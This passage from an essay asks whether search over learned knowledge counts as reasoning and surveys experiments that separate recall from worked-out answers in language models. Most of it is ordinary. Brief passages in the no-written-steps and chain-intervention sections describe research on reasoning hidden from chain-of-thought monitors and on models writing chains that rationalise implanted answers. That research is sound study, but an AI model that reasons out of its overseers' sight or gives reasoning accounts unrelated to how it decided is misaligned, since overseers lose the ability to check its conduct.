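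Bottou (2011), in *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning*, suggests defining reasoning as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". One of his examples is a system that recognizes faces. Photos labelled with people's names are scarce, but pairs of faces are easy to collect. Two faces in one picture usually belong to different people, and faces in successive video frames usually belong to the same person. A network can learn from these pairs to turn any face into a compact description. A small classifier can use these descriptions to learn to name people from a few labelled photos. Bottou regards combining trained parts this way as a rudimentary form of reasoning.

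The word "algebraically" matters because an algebra's operations produce the same kind of thing they take in, so they can be repeated without limit. Tree search likewise takes move probabilities and a value for a position and returns better ones, which is why expert iteration can feed its results back into the next search.

With Bottou's definition as the first premise, the argument runs:

1. Reasoning is manipulating acquired knowledge, by rules, to answer a new question.
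2. Learned moves, heuristics and evaluations are acquired knowledge.
3. Search manipulates them by rules when it joins moves into lines, evaluates where the lines end and carries the results back.
4. The question is often new, in that the system never learned its answer.
5. Therefore search over learned pieces is, in those cases, reasoning.

Premise 4 is the reply to the objection that search over learned pieces is only repeated recall. Suppose a system has learned 20 kinds of proof step and a theorem needs ten steps in the right order. There are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences. Even perfect recall of each step may not identify which sequence works.

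Premise 1 is easier to attack, because the definition is very broad. Bottou's list of reasoning systems includes logic, probability and Newtonian mechanics, but also mythology and astrology, so reasoning in his sense need not be reliable. It need not involve search either. The face recognizer doesn't try alternative ways of joining its parts, and Bottou hoped that informal reasoning could avoid computationally intensive searches through logical formulas. His definition therefore supports counting search over learned pieces as reasoning, but not the further claim that reasoning begins with search.

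People also reason with learned pieces. A mathematician who proves a new theorem uses induction, proof by contradiction and lemmas from textbooks, and nobody calls the proof recall because its pieces were learned. So having learned its pieces can't disqualify a program from reasoning. The program may still differ from the mathematician in other ways. For example, a mathematician who doubts a lemma can stop and prove it, while AlphaZero can't re-examine its value network during a game.

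### Brute force

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining up to 200 million positions a second, about 2,500 times as many as AlphaZero. Engineers and chess masters largely designed its evaluation of positions, choosing the features it should measure. To many people this seemed like mechanical calculation, the opposite of thought.

Being mechanical can't alone disqualify search as reasoning, since everything a computer does is mechanical, and so is checking a proof line by line. A stronger objection is that Deep Blue examined vast numbers of moves that no good player would consider. But a program avoids such moves by knowing which ones are promising, and the sceptic has already dismissed learned knowledge as recall.

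Together, the two complaints prevent any program from counting as reasoning, because critics call it mechanical if it searches a lot and call it recall if it searches little. Grandmasters also combine a small search with a great deal of learned knowledge, so a critic who makes both complaints needs to explain why that combination is reasoning in a grandmaster but not in a program.

### Grasping why one step supports the next

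One thought can lead to another without any reasoning. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) imagines a gloomy person who, after thinking "I am having so much fun", always thinks about the suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the person doesn't treat the first as a reason for it. Someone who remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet treats the rain as a reason for that conclusion.

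Under Boghossian's Taking Condition, a person infers a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it and draw it because of that. A search program may produce a correct line of play without any part of it taking one step to support another.

This condition excludes much more than search programs. Boghossian wants a notion of inference that makes thinkers responsible for how well they reason, and people hold a machine's designers or users responsible rather than the machine itself. He also excludes the human visual system and the piping plover, which fakes a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for visitors it has learned are harmless. He accepts that a weaker notion, in which one state leads to another because of its content, may describe what animals and machines do.

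The condition doesn't require search either. The rain example in Boghossian (2012), *What is inference?*, is a central case of reasoning, even though it is quick, nearly automatic and involves no comparison of alternatives.

One difficulty is a regress, because if people had to infer that their premises support the conclusion, that inference would need another, and so on. Boghossian answers that the most basic cases rest on intuition, and that a general intention can guide someone without further inference, as when a tennis player intends to use a backhand for any ball on the left. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the taking condition can't account for all the knowledge people gain by inference, and that inference can be understood without it.

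On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's less demanding account in *Inferential transitions*, a mind infers when it moves between sentence-like representations under a rule built into its architecture. The rule must operate on the structure of the representations, regardless of what they are about. It may even be a bad rule, such as one that concludes from wet streets that it must have rained. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, stress that a mistaken inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a student's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Similarly, a model's mistakes don't by themselves show that it isn't reasoning.

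A program that searches for formal proofs comes close to meeting this standard, because it works on sentences in a formal language and applies rules to their structure. A chess program's rules are just as general, but a chess position isn't obviously like a sentence.

The network that suggests the steps may still work by association. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they only associate. On their account, a transition is associative if only non-rational interventions can change it. In chess, this test distinguishes the network from the search. A policy network that favours capturing a poisoned pawn will keep favouring it until someone retrains the network, but a search drops the capture soon after finding the reply that refutes it, and a refutation is roughly what counts as a reason in chess. So a system may respond to reasons even if none of its learned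 pieces does. But Gottlieb and colleagues also point out that part of a system can infer when the whole does not, as the visual system does when a person sees.

Another account, by Cameron Buckner, treats inference as a refined kind of association. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, but one group has learned to attack those that get stuck in a sandy riverbed. For Buckner, a lioness who recognizes that kind of situation and acts on it is making an inference. By that standard, a policy network's instant choice might also count as inference. The three accounts differ on which systems reason, but none uses the comparison of alternatives as its test for reasoning.

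### Whether the pieces already contain the answer

The sceptic can also say that search only brings out an answer the learned pieces already contained. In one sense, this is true of all deduction, because axioms imply every theorem that can be proved from them. Boghossian notes that jumping straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem would still be bad reasoning. Whether search counts as reasoning depends on how much work it takes to get from the pieces to the answer.

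For a system that samples its steps from a learned policy, that work can be measured. If p is the probability that one attempt without search produces the solution, the search has to make up for

log₂(1/p) bits

where each bit is one halving of the possibilities. In the example with 20 kinds of step and a ten-step proof, a policy with no preferences leaves the search about 43 bits. If the policy gives the right step a probability of one half each time, it supplies 33 of those bits and leaves ten, or about 1,000 attempts. If it gives the right step a probability of 99%, the first attempt succeeds nine times in ten and the search has almost nothing to add.

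The sceptic is right in the last case. One real example is the Sudoku solver whose first pass usually filled in the whole grid. A value network could have the same effect, since a program with a perfect one would only need to look one move ahead. But this depends on the system and the problem, so it can't show that search over learned pieces is always recall.

Retrieval can also require inference. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that even when a language model repeats a text from its training data, choosing which text to produce is an extraordinarily difficult inference problem. Whether the choice requires inference depends on how the system makes it. A system may need inference to match a question to a relevant passage that uses different words, but not to find an exact match in a list.

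### Imitated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, hold that reasoning models do reason, without claiming that they understand anything. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely behavioural. On this view, a model is reasoning when it imitates how people think aloud, tests the results and tries again. Children also learn to reason partly by imitation, and adults often use methods whose principles they don't fully grasp.

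Kempt and Lavie concede that such models lack common sense and any grounding in experience, which makes their reasoning brittle. They also concede that one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and they count simulated reasoning as only a part of what people do.

Their definition depends partly on process, though it sounds behavioural. It includes testing a result and trying again, and two systems with the same output may differ in whether they do this. The phrase "one's own intellectual capacity" also excludes a system that repeats someone else's solutions, however good its behaviour looks.

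In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the programmer Sean Goedecke calls whether models "really" reason the least interesting question about chains of thought. He was responding to a study that trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to shift letters along the alphabet. The network failed on unfamiliar combinations, and the study concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning may be a mirage. Goedecke objects that philosophers have no agreed definition of real reasoning, and that the study never compared the model with people, who also rely on templates and fail outside their own field.

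Goedecke nevertheless uses his own definition, in which reasoning requires choosing between several approaches, while following a set algorithm, as in the letter task, is only computation. But tree search is a set algorithm for choosing between several approaches, so it counts as both under his definition. His criticism is still useful because much of the disagreement disappears once people say which process they mean. Four unusual cases show which definitions give believable answers.

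### A machine with every reply on a list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold any typed conversation lasting up to an hour. A large team of programmers first lists every possible conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

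Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man named Jones who plays two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but the intelligence they show is the grandmasters'. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

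*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this. If that is right, the example doesn't prove that judging intelligence requires looking inside the machine.

Block calls the machine a "string-searcher", but it searches only in the sense that someone searches a telephone book. It doesn't generate candidates or compare their merits. It also doesn't meet Bottou's definition of reasoning, because no conversation is new to it. Block allows that a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. That reply supports the case for Deep Blue, because its engineers had not thought of its moves and could not have beaten Kasparov themselves.

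Some critics think language models are much like Block's machine. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a model as a mapping from each possible context to probabilities for the next token. On this view, text that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in the training data, and Højer prefers to call the process inference, in the statistician's sense. But AlphaZero with a fixed number of simulations and no randomness is also a mapping, from positions to moves, and it computes that mapping by searching. Describing a system by its inputs and outputs therefore can't rule out search inside it.

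A model can't store such a mapping as a list either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, say that language models are not literally like Block's machine, because they have limited capacity to memorize and produce text absent from their training data. They also warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that because developers first trained a model to predict tokens, it can do nothing else.

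### An endgame tablebase

An endgame tablebase is a real lookup machine, and exhaustive search produces what it stores. Programs build these tables backwards from checkmate or from known wins. A simple version works as follows:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
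4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Réti's endgame has four pieces, so a table gives its result at once, without calculating king routes. Lichess' *Op1*, which announces tables for a large group of eight-piece endings, describes a harder example from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match. It took about thirty years to establish convincingly that moving the bishop to h1 was the only way to draw, and the new tables confirm this instantly.

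A program that looks up the bishop move is recalling it, even though a search once found it. That search needed only the rules and enough computing power to cover about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions, and it used no learned pieces.

The tables also show that compression isn't a sign of reasoning. Ordinary compression software shrinks them to 63 tebibytes, little more than one bit per position, by exploiting regularities in the stored values.

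A program may face a position with nine pieces that is in none of its tables. It searches forward until captures lead to positions that are in the tables, looks up their exact results and works back to a move. Every evaluation in this search is strictly recall, but the chosen move is not, because no table contained it. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that combining recalled results can only give more recall. Whether the search counts as reasoning depends on whether working out consequences by rule is enough.

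### Trying everything

A program that wrote out every possible string of symbols in order of length and sent each to a perfect proof checker would eventually prove any theorem that has a proof. This is explicit search, so it seems to count as reasoning under the proposal that reasoning is search. It arguably counts under Bottou's definition too, if the axioms and the rules of logic are the program's acquired knowledge.

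Most people would hesitate to say that this program reasons. It is like a thief trying every combination on a bicycle lock, since its ten-thousandth attempt is no better informed than its first. The checker guarantees that an accepted proof is correct, but the program has no measure of which failed attempts were close.

Knowing where an attempt first went off course would shorten the search enormously, as in Wolf and colleagues' theory. A proof checker can't find that point, because it can confirm that a step is legal but not that it is useful. A learned evaluation can at least estimate a step's usefulness.

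A search looks like reasoning when it uses knowledge to decide what to try next and changes course when an attempt fails. Learned pieces supply that knowledge, so the sceptic is wrong to count them against reasoning. Without them, search is blind enumeration, which looks least like reasoning even though, measured in bits, it leaves the most for search to do. A large contribution from search therefore isn't enough to make a process reasoning.

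### AlphaProof

AlphaProof searches for proofs in the formal language Lean. A network that has learned which steps tend to be useful guides the search, and Lean's checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved a fourth. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

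AlphaProof also kept training after it received the problems. It generated variations of each one, tried to prove them and learned from the proofs it found. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) describes an interview in which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said the system first tries variants, such as the same statement for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit.

The first problem of the 2024 Olympiad shows why this can help. It asks for which real numbers α the sum

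⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If α is a whole number, nothing needs rounding and the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. This is a multiple of n for every n only if α is even. The special case suggests the answer, and also a way to prove it. Subtracting an even whole number from α changes the sum by a multiple of n, so it is enough to check values of α between −1 and 1. (This is one route a person might take, not a record of AlphaProof's work.)

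Training on variants blurs the line between amortized inference and search. By the third day, the network may find the right steps almost immediately, leaving little for the final search to do. The network learned what it needed after the question arrived and because of it, so this isn't recall if recall means producing what it had learned before the question came. Someone who looked only at the final search might still conclude that the network was recalling the proof.

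Two of the objections are also weaker against AlphaProof than against a chess program, because AlphaProof's search is selective and the rules for checking whether one step follows from another apply to any subject matter. AlphaProof doesn't meet Boghossian's condition, since nobody would hold it responsible for a bad proof, but no other program would meet that condition either.

### The proofs of 2026

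The claim that models only retrieve is easiest to test on questions whose answers nobody knew. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. One AI result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof's discovery to 18 October and its Lean version to the next day.

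In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. According to a December 2026 article in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

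A model can't look up a proof that nobody has written, so these results refute the claim that models only retrieve finished answers, though models may still retrieve the pieces they build a proof from. The experts who accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the strong nuclear force, said that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on (discussed in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' November 2026 report on the proof). But new human proofs also rest on earlier work, and a model that retrieves pieces could still be reasoning.

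*Quantifying the mathocalypse* reports that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support another suspicion, that AI mainly succeeds by finding counterexamples, which might need less insight than a general proof.

A correct proof reveals little about how it was found. A proof checker gives the same verdict whether a model found the proof on its first attempt or its millionth, and it would accept the same proof from a program that tried everything. Blind enumeration isn't feasible, though, because even with only two choices for each word, a 2,000-word paper could take about 10⁶⁰⁰ forms. Learned knowledge must have narrowed the possibilities enormously, but the finished proof doesn't show how much searching remained.

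A correct proof doesn't show how well its author understands it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Their complaint is about the purpose of mathematics, so someone can agree with it and still believe that the models reasoned their way to the proofs.

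## How to test whether an answer was recalled or worked out

An answer seldom shows how a system produced it, so researchers vary the conditions and see how the system's answers change. If they can read a network's activations, they can also use patching and probing, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. Outsiders usually can't read the activations of commercial language models, so most tests of those models rely on what they write.

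### Giving the model more time

The simplest test is to let a model write more before it answers and check whether its accuracy rises. Extra time should help a search but not a lookup. This reasoning works for Braun's chess program, which got stronger with more simulations.

Checking whether thinking improves an answer doesn't show whether a language model recalled it or worked it out, because thinking also helps models remember. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose chain of thought can be switched on or off. The questions asked for plain facts, such as the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. They came from SimpleQA-Verified (1,000 questions, 903 of which needed only a single fact) and EntityQuestions (1,000 questions built from simple templates). The models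 could not search the web, and the researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not gain detectably more than the simple ones, although few questions had those labels.

To test whether extra computation alone raises accuracy, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original chain. With this meaningless text, single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so part of the gain came from the extra computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

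The content of the chains also helped. The researchers listed the facts in each chain, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest. Even with thinking switched off, the model did better with this list than with filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, the list worked as well as the full chain it replaced. For instance, the model first gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly when the prompt included facts about the earlier kings.

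Nobody can deduce the tenth king from the first nine, but these related facts make the tenth king's name easier to retrieve, much as running through the alphabet can bring back a forgotten surname. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly, and 5–15% of the facts they had not stored.

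Because of priming, a recalled answer can also depend on what the chain contains. On SimpleQA-Verified, chains with at least one false fact led to a right answer 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% for chains with only correct facts. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 32.2% and 71.1%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained between chains written for the same question.

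A lack of improvement can also mislead, because a model may use its reasoning time poorly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recall facts better when a prompt tells them to think step by step, though they don't need that instruction for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning can also improve their recall.

The test is more informative when the answer can't be in memory, as in a Countdown puzzle with randomly chosen numbers. Thinking can't help the model retrieve the solution to such a puzzle, but it may still help by adding computation, even if the model never compares candidates.

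### Forbidding written steps

The opposite test makes a model answer immediately. If it still gets the answer right, it either had the answer stored or worked it out silently. If it gets the answer right only when it can write first, writing helped, but the king of Nepal example shows that writing may have helped the model remember.

Some researchers report the results as the time a person would need for problems that a model can solve without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in an American school competition 3.5 minutes, and that this time was doubling every nine months across successive models. In December 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reported from the UK AI Security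 Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models.

These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, and in Greenblatt's study Claude Opus 4.5 itself supplied them. They don't measure the length of the model's calculation. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because the right idea is hard to find, while a model that learned the idea in training needs only the few steps that follow from it.

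Questions that chain facts together give a more direct count of steps. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four steps. Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's thinking, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance that the model still sometimes used hidden thinking.

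In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could combine facts they could already recall. They first checked that a model could recall every fact in a chain, then asked a question that required all of them, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. With thinking off, the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37–64% of two-fact questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more facts. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of three-fact questions. Their accuracy fell on longer chains, with Kimi's dropping from 81% at four facts to 29% at six.

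Knowing each fact was often not enough to answer a question that combined them, unless the model had also stored the combined answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because the actress and the country appeared together in its training text. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together.

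Invented facts rule out such shortcuts, but models may handle them differently from facts they learned in their original training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models could not combine two invented facts they had learned in extra training, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The ability to combine facts also depends on scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on two-step questions with the facts in the prompt. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better than guessing, answering about 50% correctly when guessing would get a third right.

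Path-finding needs no stored facts. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used maps in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. The model had to name the first point on the branch that leads to a given target, which requires tracing the whole branch. Without written steps, GPT-5.4 did detectably better than chance on branches of up to seven steps. The researchers also trained other models on branches of a single length, with only the final answer as feedback. None learned the task when the training branches were longer than five steps, but models trained on five-step branches could then handle branches of up to eight.

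A model that fails without written steps may lack the right training rather than the capacity. In earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite, small networks trained on a mixture of short and long paths handled at least 15 steps in a single pass. When models learned to write out the path backwards from the target, they soon handled 20 steps, the most the researchers tried. Models may also plan little before they start to write. When Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed hidden states in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, they found only a short planning horizon.

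Forbidding written steps doesn't keep the amount of computation constant, either. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, meaningless text such as a row of numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on maths problems from 45% to 51%. In Greenblatt's test of chained facts, counting from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. The 34% given above is the score with counting.

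Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring the longest series of dependent calculations that can run in a model without passing through anything readable, such as a written token. Filler tokens don't lengthen this series in an ordinary transformer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) finds that models reason better without written steps if they predict text better or have certain changes to their architecture. A result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

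### Making the puzzle larger

Some puzzles can be made any size, so researchers can test a model on versions whose solutions it is unlikely to have stored. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. A model that has memorized solutions should fail at the first unfamiliar size, while one that works them out should continue, writing about twice as much for each extra disk.

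In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four such puzzles to several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared these two with versions that don't think first. On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did about as well or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds failed almost every time. Near that size, the thinking models also began to write less, although they were mostly far below their length limits.

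Putting the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made no difference. A model that has the procedure doesn't need to search for a solution, so this suggests that poor search didn't cause the failures.

The sharp collapse may partly reflect the scoring, which required every move to be legal. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks about three times in 100,000. Its score falls almost to zero even though its accuracy per move stays the same. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the same effect for tokens. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a solution of 10,000 tokens is perfect only 37% of the time.

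Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so a constant chance of error per move doesn't fully explain its mistakes. If the chance were constant, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves whatever the size of the puzzle.

Critics found a plainer error in another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that with k seats and N pairs, the puzzle is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat with three seats can therefore take at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs and scored the models as failing those impossible puzzles.

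The error doesn't affect the result for River Crossing with three pairs, which is more revealing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not solve this 11-move puzzle and typically made an illegal move after about four moves. The same model almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing is rarer on the web, so the model had seen fewer examples. If so, its success depended on how familiar the puzzle was. But a simple routine also solves the Tower of Hanoi without comparing any alternatives, while someone new to River Crossing has to try different crossings, so the model may have been better at following a learned routine than at searching.

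These models date from early 2025. Models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so a collapse at around eight disks can't be a general limit on chain-of-thought reasoning. Newer models still become less accurate as problems get larger if they can't write out their reasoning, as Kimi did when the number of facts rose from three to six.

#### Whether longer chains mean harder problems

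If a chain of thought is a search, one might expect harder problems to produce longer chains. Shojaee and colleagues found that chains grew with difficulty only up to the point where accuracy collapsed. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) describes models that write long chains for simple questions, such as finding the time 1,000 days later, without becoming more accurate.

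The position of the right solution in the chain is a better clue than the chain's length. On simple puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one late, as a search would. On the hardest puzzles, it often stuck with an early wrong answer. Chains of equal length can therefore contain very different amounts of useful search, and a chain made only of filler such as "Let me think." contains none.

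### Changing the chain and the memory separately

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tried to influence a model's chain of thought and its memory independently, using multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer. To influence the chain, they inserted a misleading cue, such as a statement that a reliable expert suggests answer B, and let the model finish. To influence the memory, they trained the model further until it associated the question with a particular wrong answer. They then counted how often the model gave the wrong answer that each method promoted.

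Both methods changed some answers in every model tested. When the cue and the implanted memory pointed to the same wrong answer, models gave it more often than with either method alone. When they pointed to different answers, some responses matched the cue and others the memory, so the same model can draw on both sources.

Both methods were less effective on questions in mathematics and logic, and on larger models. Models trained by distillation were affected more often than models trained by reinforcement learning, and were more likely to write a chain of thought that argued for the implanted answer. In those cases the model had learned the answer first and then produced reasons for it, so a chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer.

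Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning dominates in larger models and in those trained by reinforcement learning. But a model may resist the cue because it relies on the reasoning it has already written, as they suppose, or because that reasoning has little effect on its answer. The cue is also an expert's opinion rather than a step in a calculation, so the experiment partly measures how suggestible a model is. The distilled models came from different families than the others, which may account for some of the contrast.

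The researchers then combined reinforcement learning with training that made a model forget memorized answers. Accuracy rose by up to 22.8% on the kind of task used in training and by up to 5.8% on other tasks. They suggest that without the forgetting step, a model can earn its reward by recalling stored answers instead of reasoning. But these figures compare the final model with the original, so they don't separate the effect of forgetting from that of reinforcement learning.

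A more precise intervention changes a step that the answer should depend on. In the long division of 3,157 by 7, the first remainder is 3. Suppose a researcher changes it to 2 in the model's chain and lets the model continue. If the model uses the changed remainder, it will get 436 with 5 left over instead of the correct answer, 451. If it still answers 451, it may have ignored that line or corrected the mistake. The text it writes after the change can help distinguish these cases. Replacing the whole chain with unrelated text is less informative, because that text may still help the model compute the answer, as the swapped maze records may have done.

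This intervention works best on calculations. With factual questions, changing a fact in the chain might also change a recalled answer, given what Gekhman and colleagues found about false facts.

### Combining the tests

Each test can go wrong in a different way, so agreement between them counts for more than a strong result on one.

| Test | Result that suggests working out | How it can mislead |
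|---|---|---|
| More thinking time | Accuracy rises on problems whose answers can't be in memory | Extra text can help without being a search; on factual questions, thinking also improves recall |
| No written steps | The model fails, but succeeds when it can write | Some stored facts also need written prompts; a model that succeeds may have worked silently |
| Larger puzzles | Accuracy holds beyond familiar sizes, and effort grows as the procedure requires | Small mistakes add up; some puzzles may be unsolvable |
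| A changed step in the chain | The answer changes as the new step implies | The model may notice the error and correct it |
| An implanted wrong answer | The model still works its way to the right one | The implanted memory may be too weak to compete |

To test whether a particular model works out its answers to Countdown puzzles, for example, a researcher could generate puzzles with random numbers, whose solutions the model is unlikely to have stored, and exclude those it can solve at once. There would be good evidence that the model works out its answers if it solved many of the remaining puzzles with its own chain of thought but few with filler of the same length, continued to succeed as the puzzles grew, and changed its answer to match when the researcher altered an intermediate sum. The results would suggest recall if the model answered familiar puzzles instantly, failed when a number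 changed, and gave the same answer when the researcher altered its chain of thought.

Even the first pattern doesn't establish explicit search, because long division would produce it too. To establish search, the researcher also needs evidence that the model generates alternatives and uses what it learns from them. With the numbers 4, 6 and 7 and the target 34, the researcher could delete the lines in which the model tried 4 + 6 and rejected it, then let the model continue many times. If it tried 4 + 6 much more often than it did with those lines in place, the model had been using the record of that failure to guide its search.
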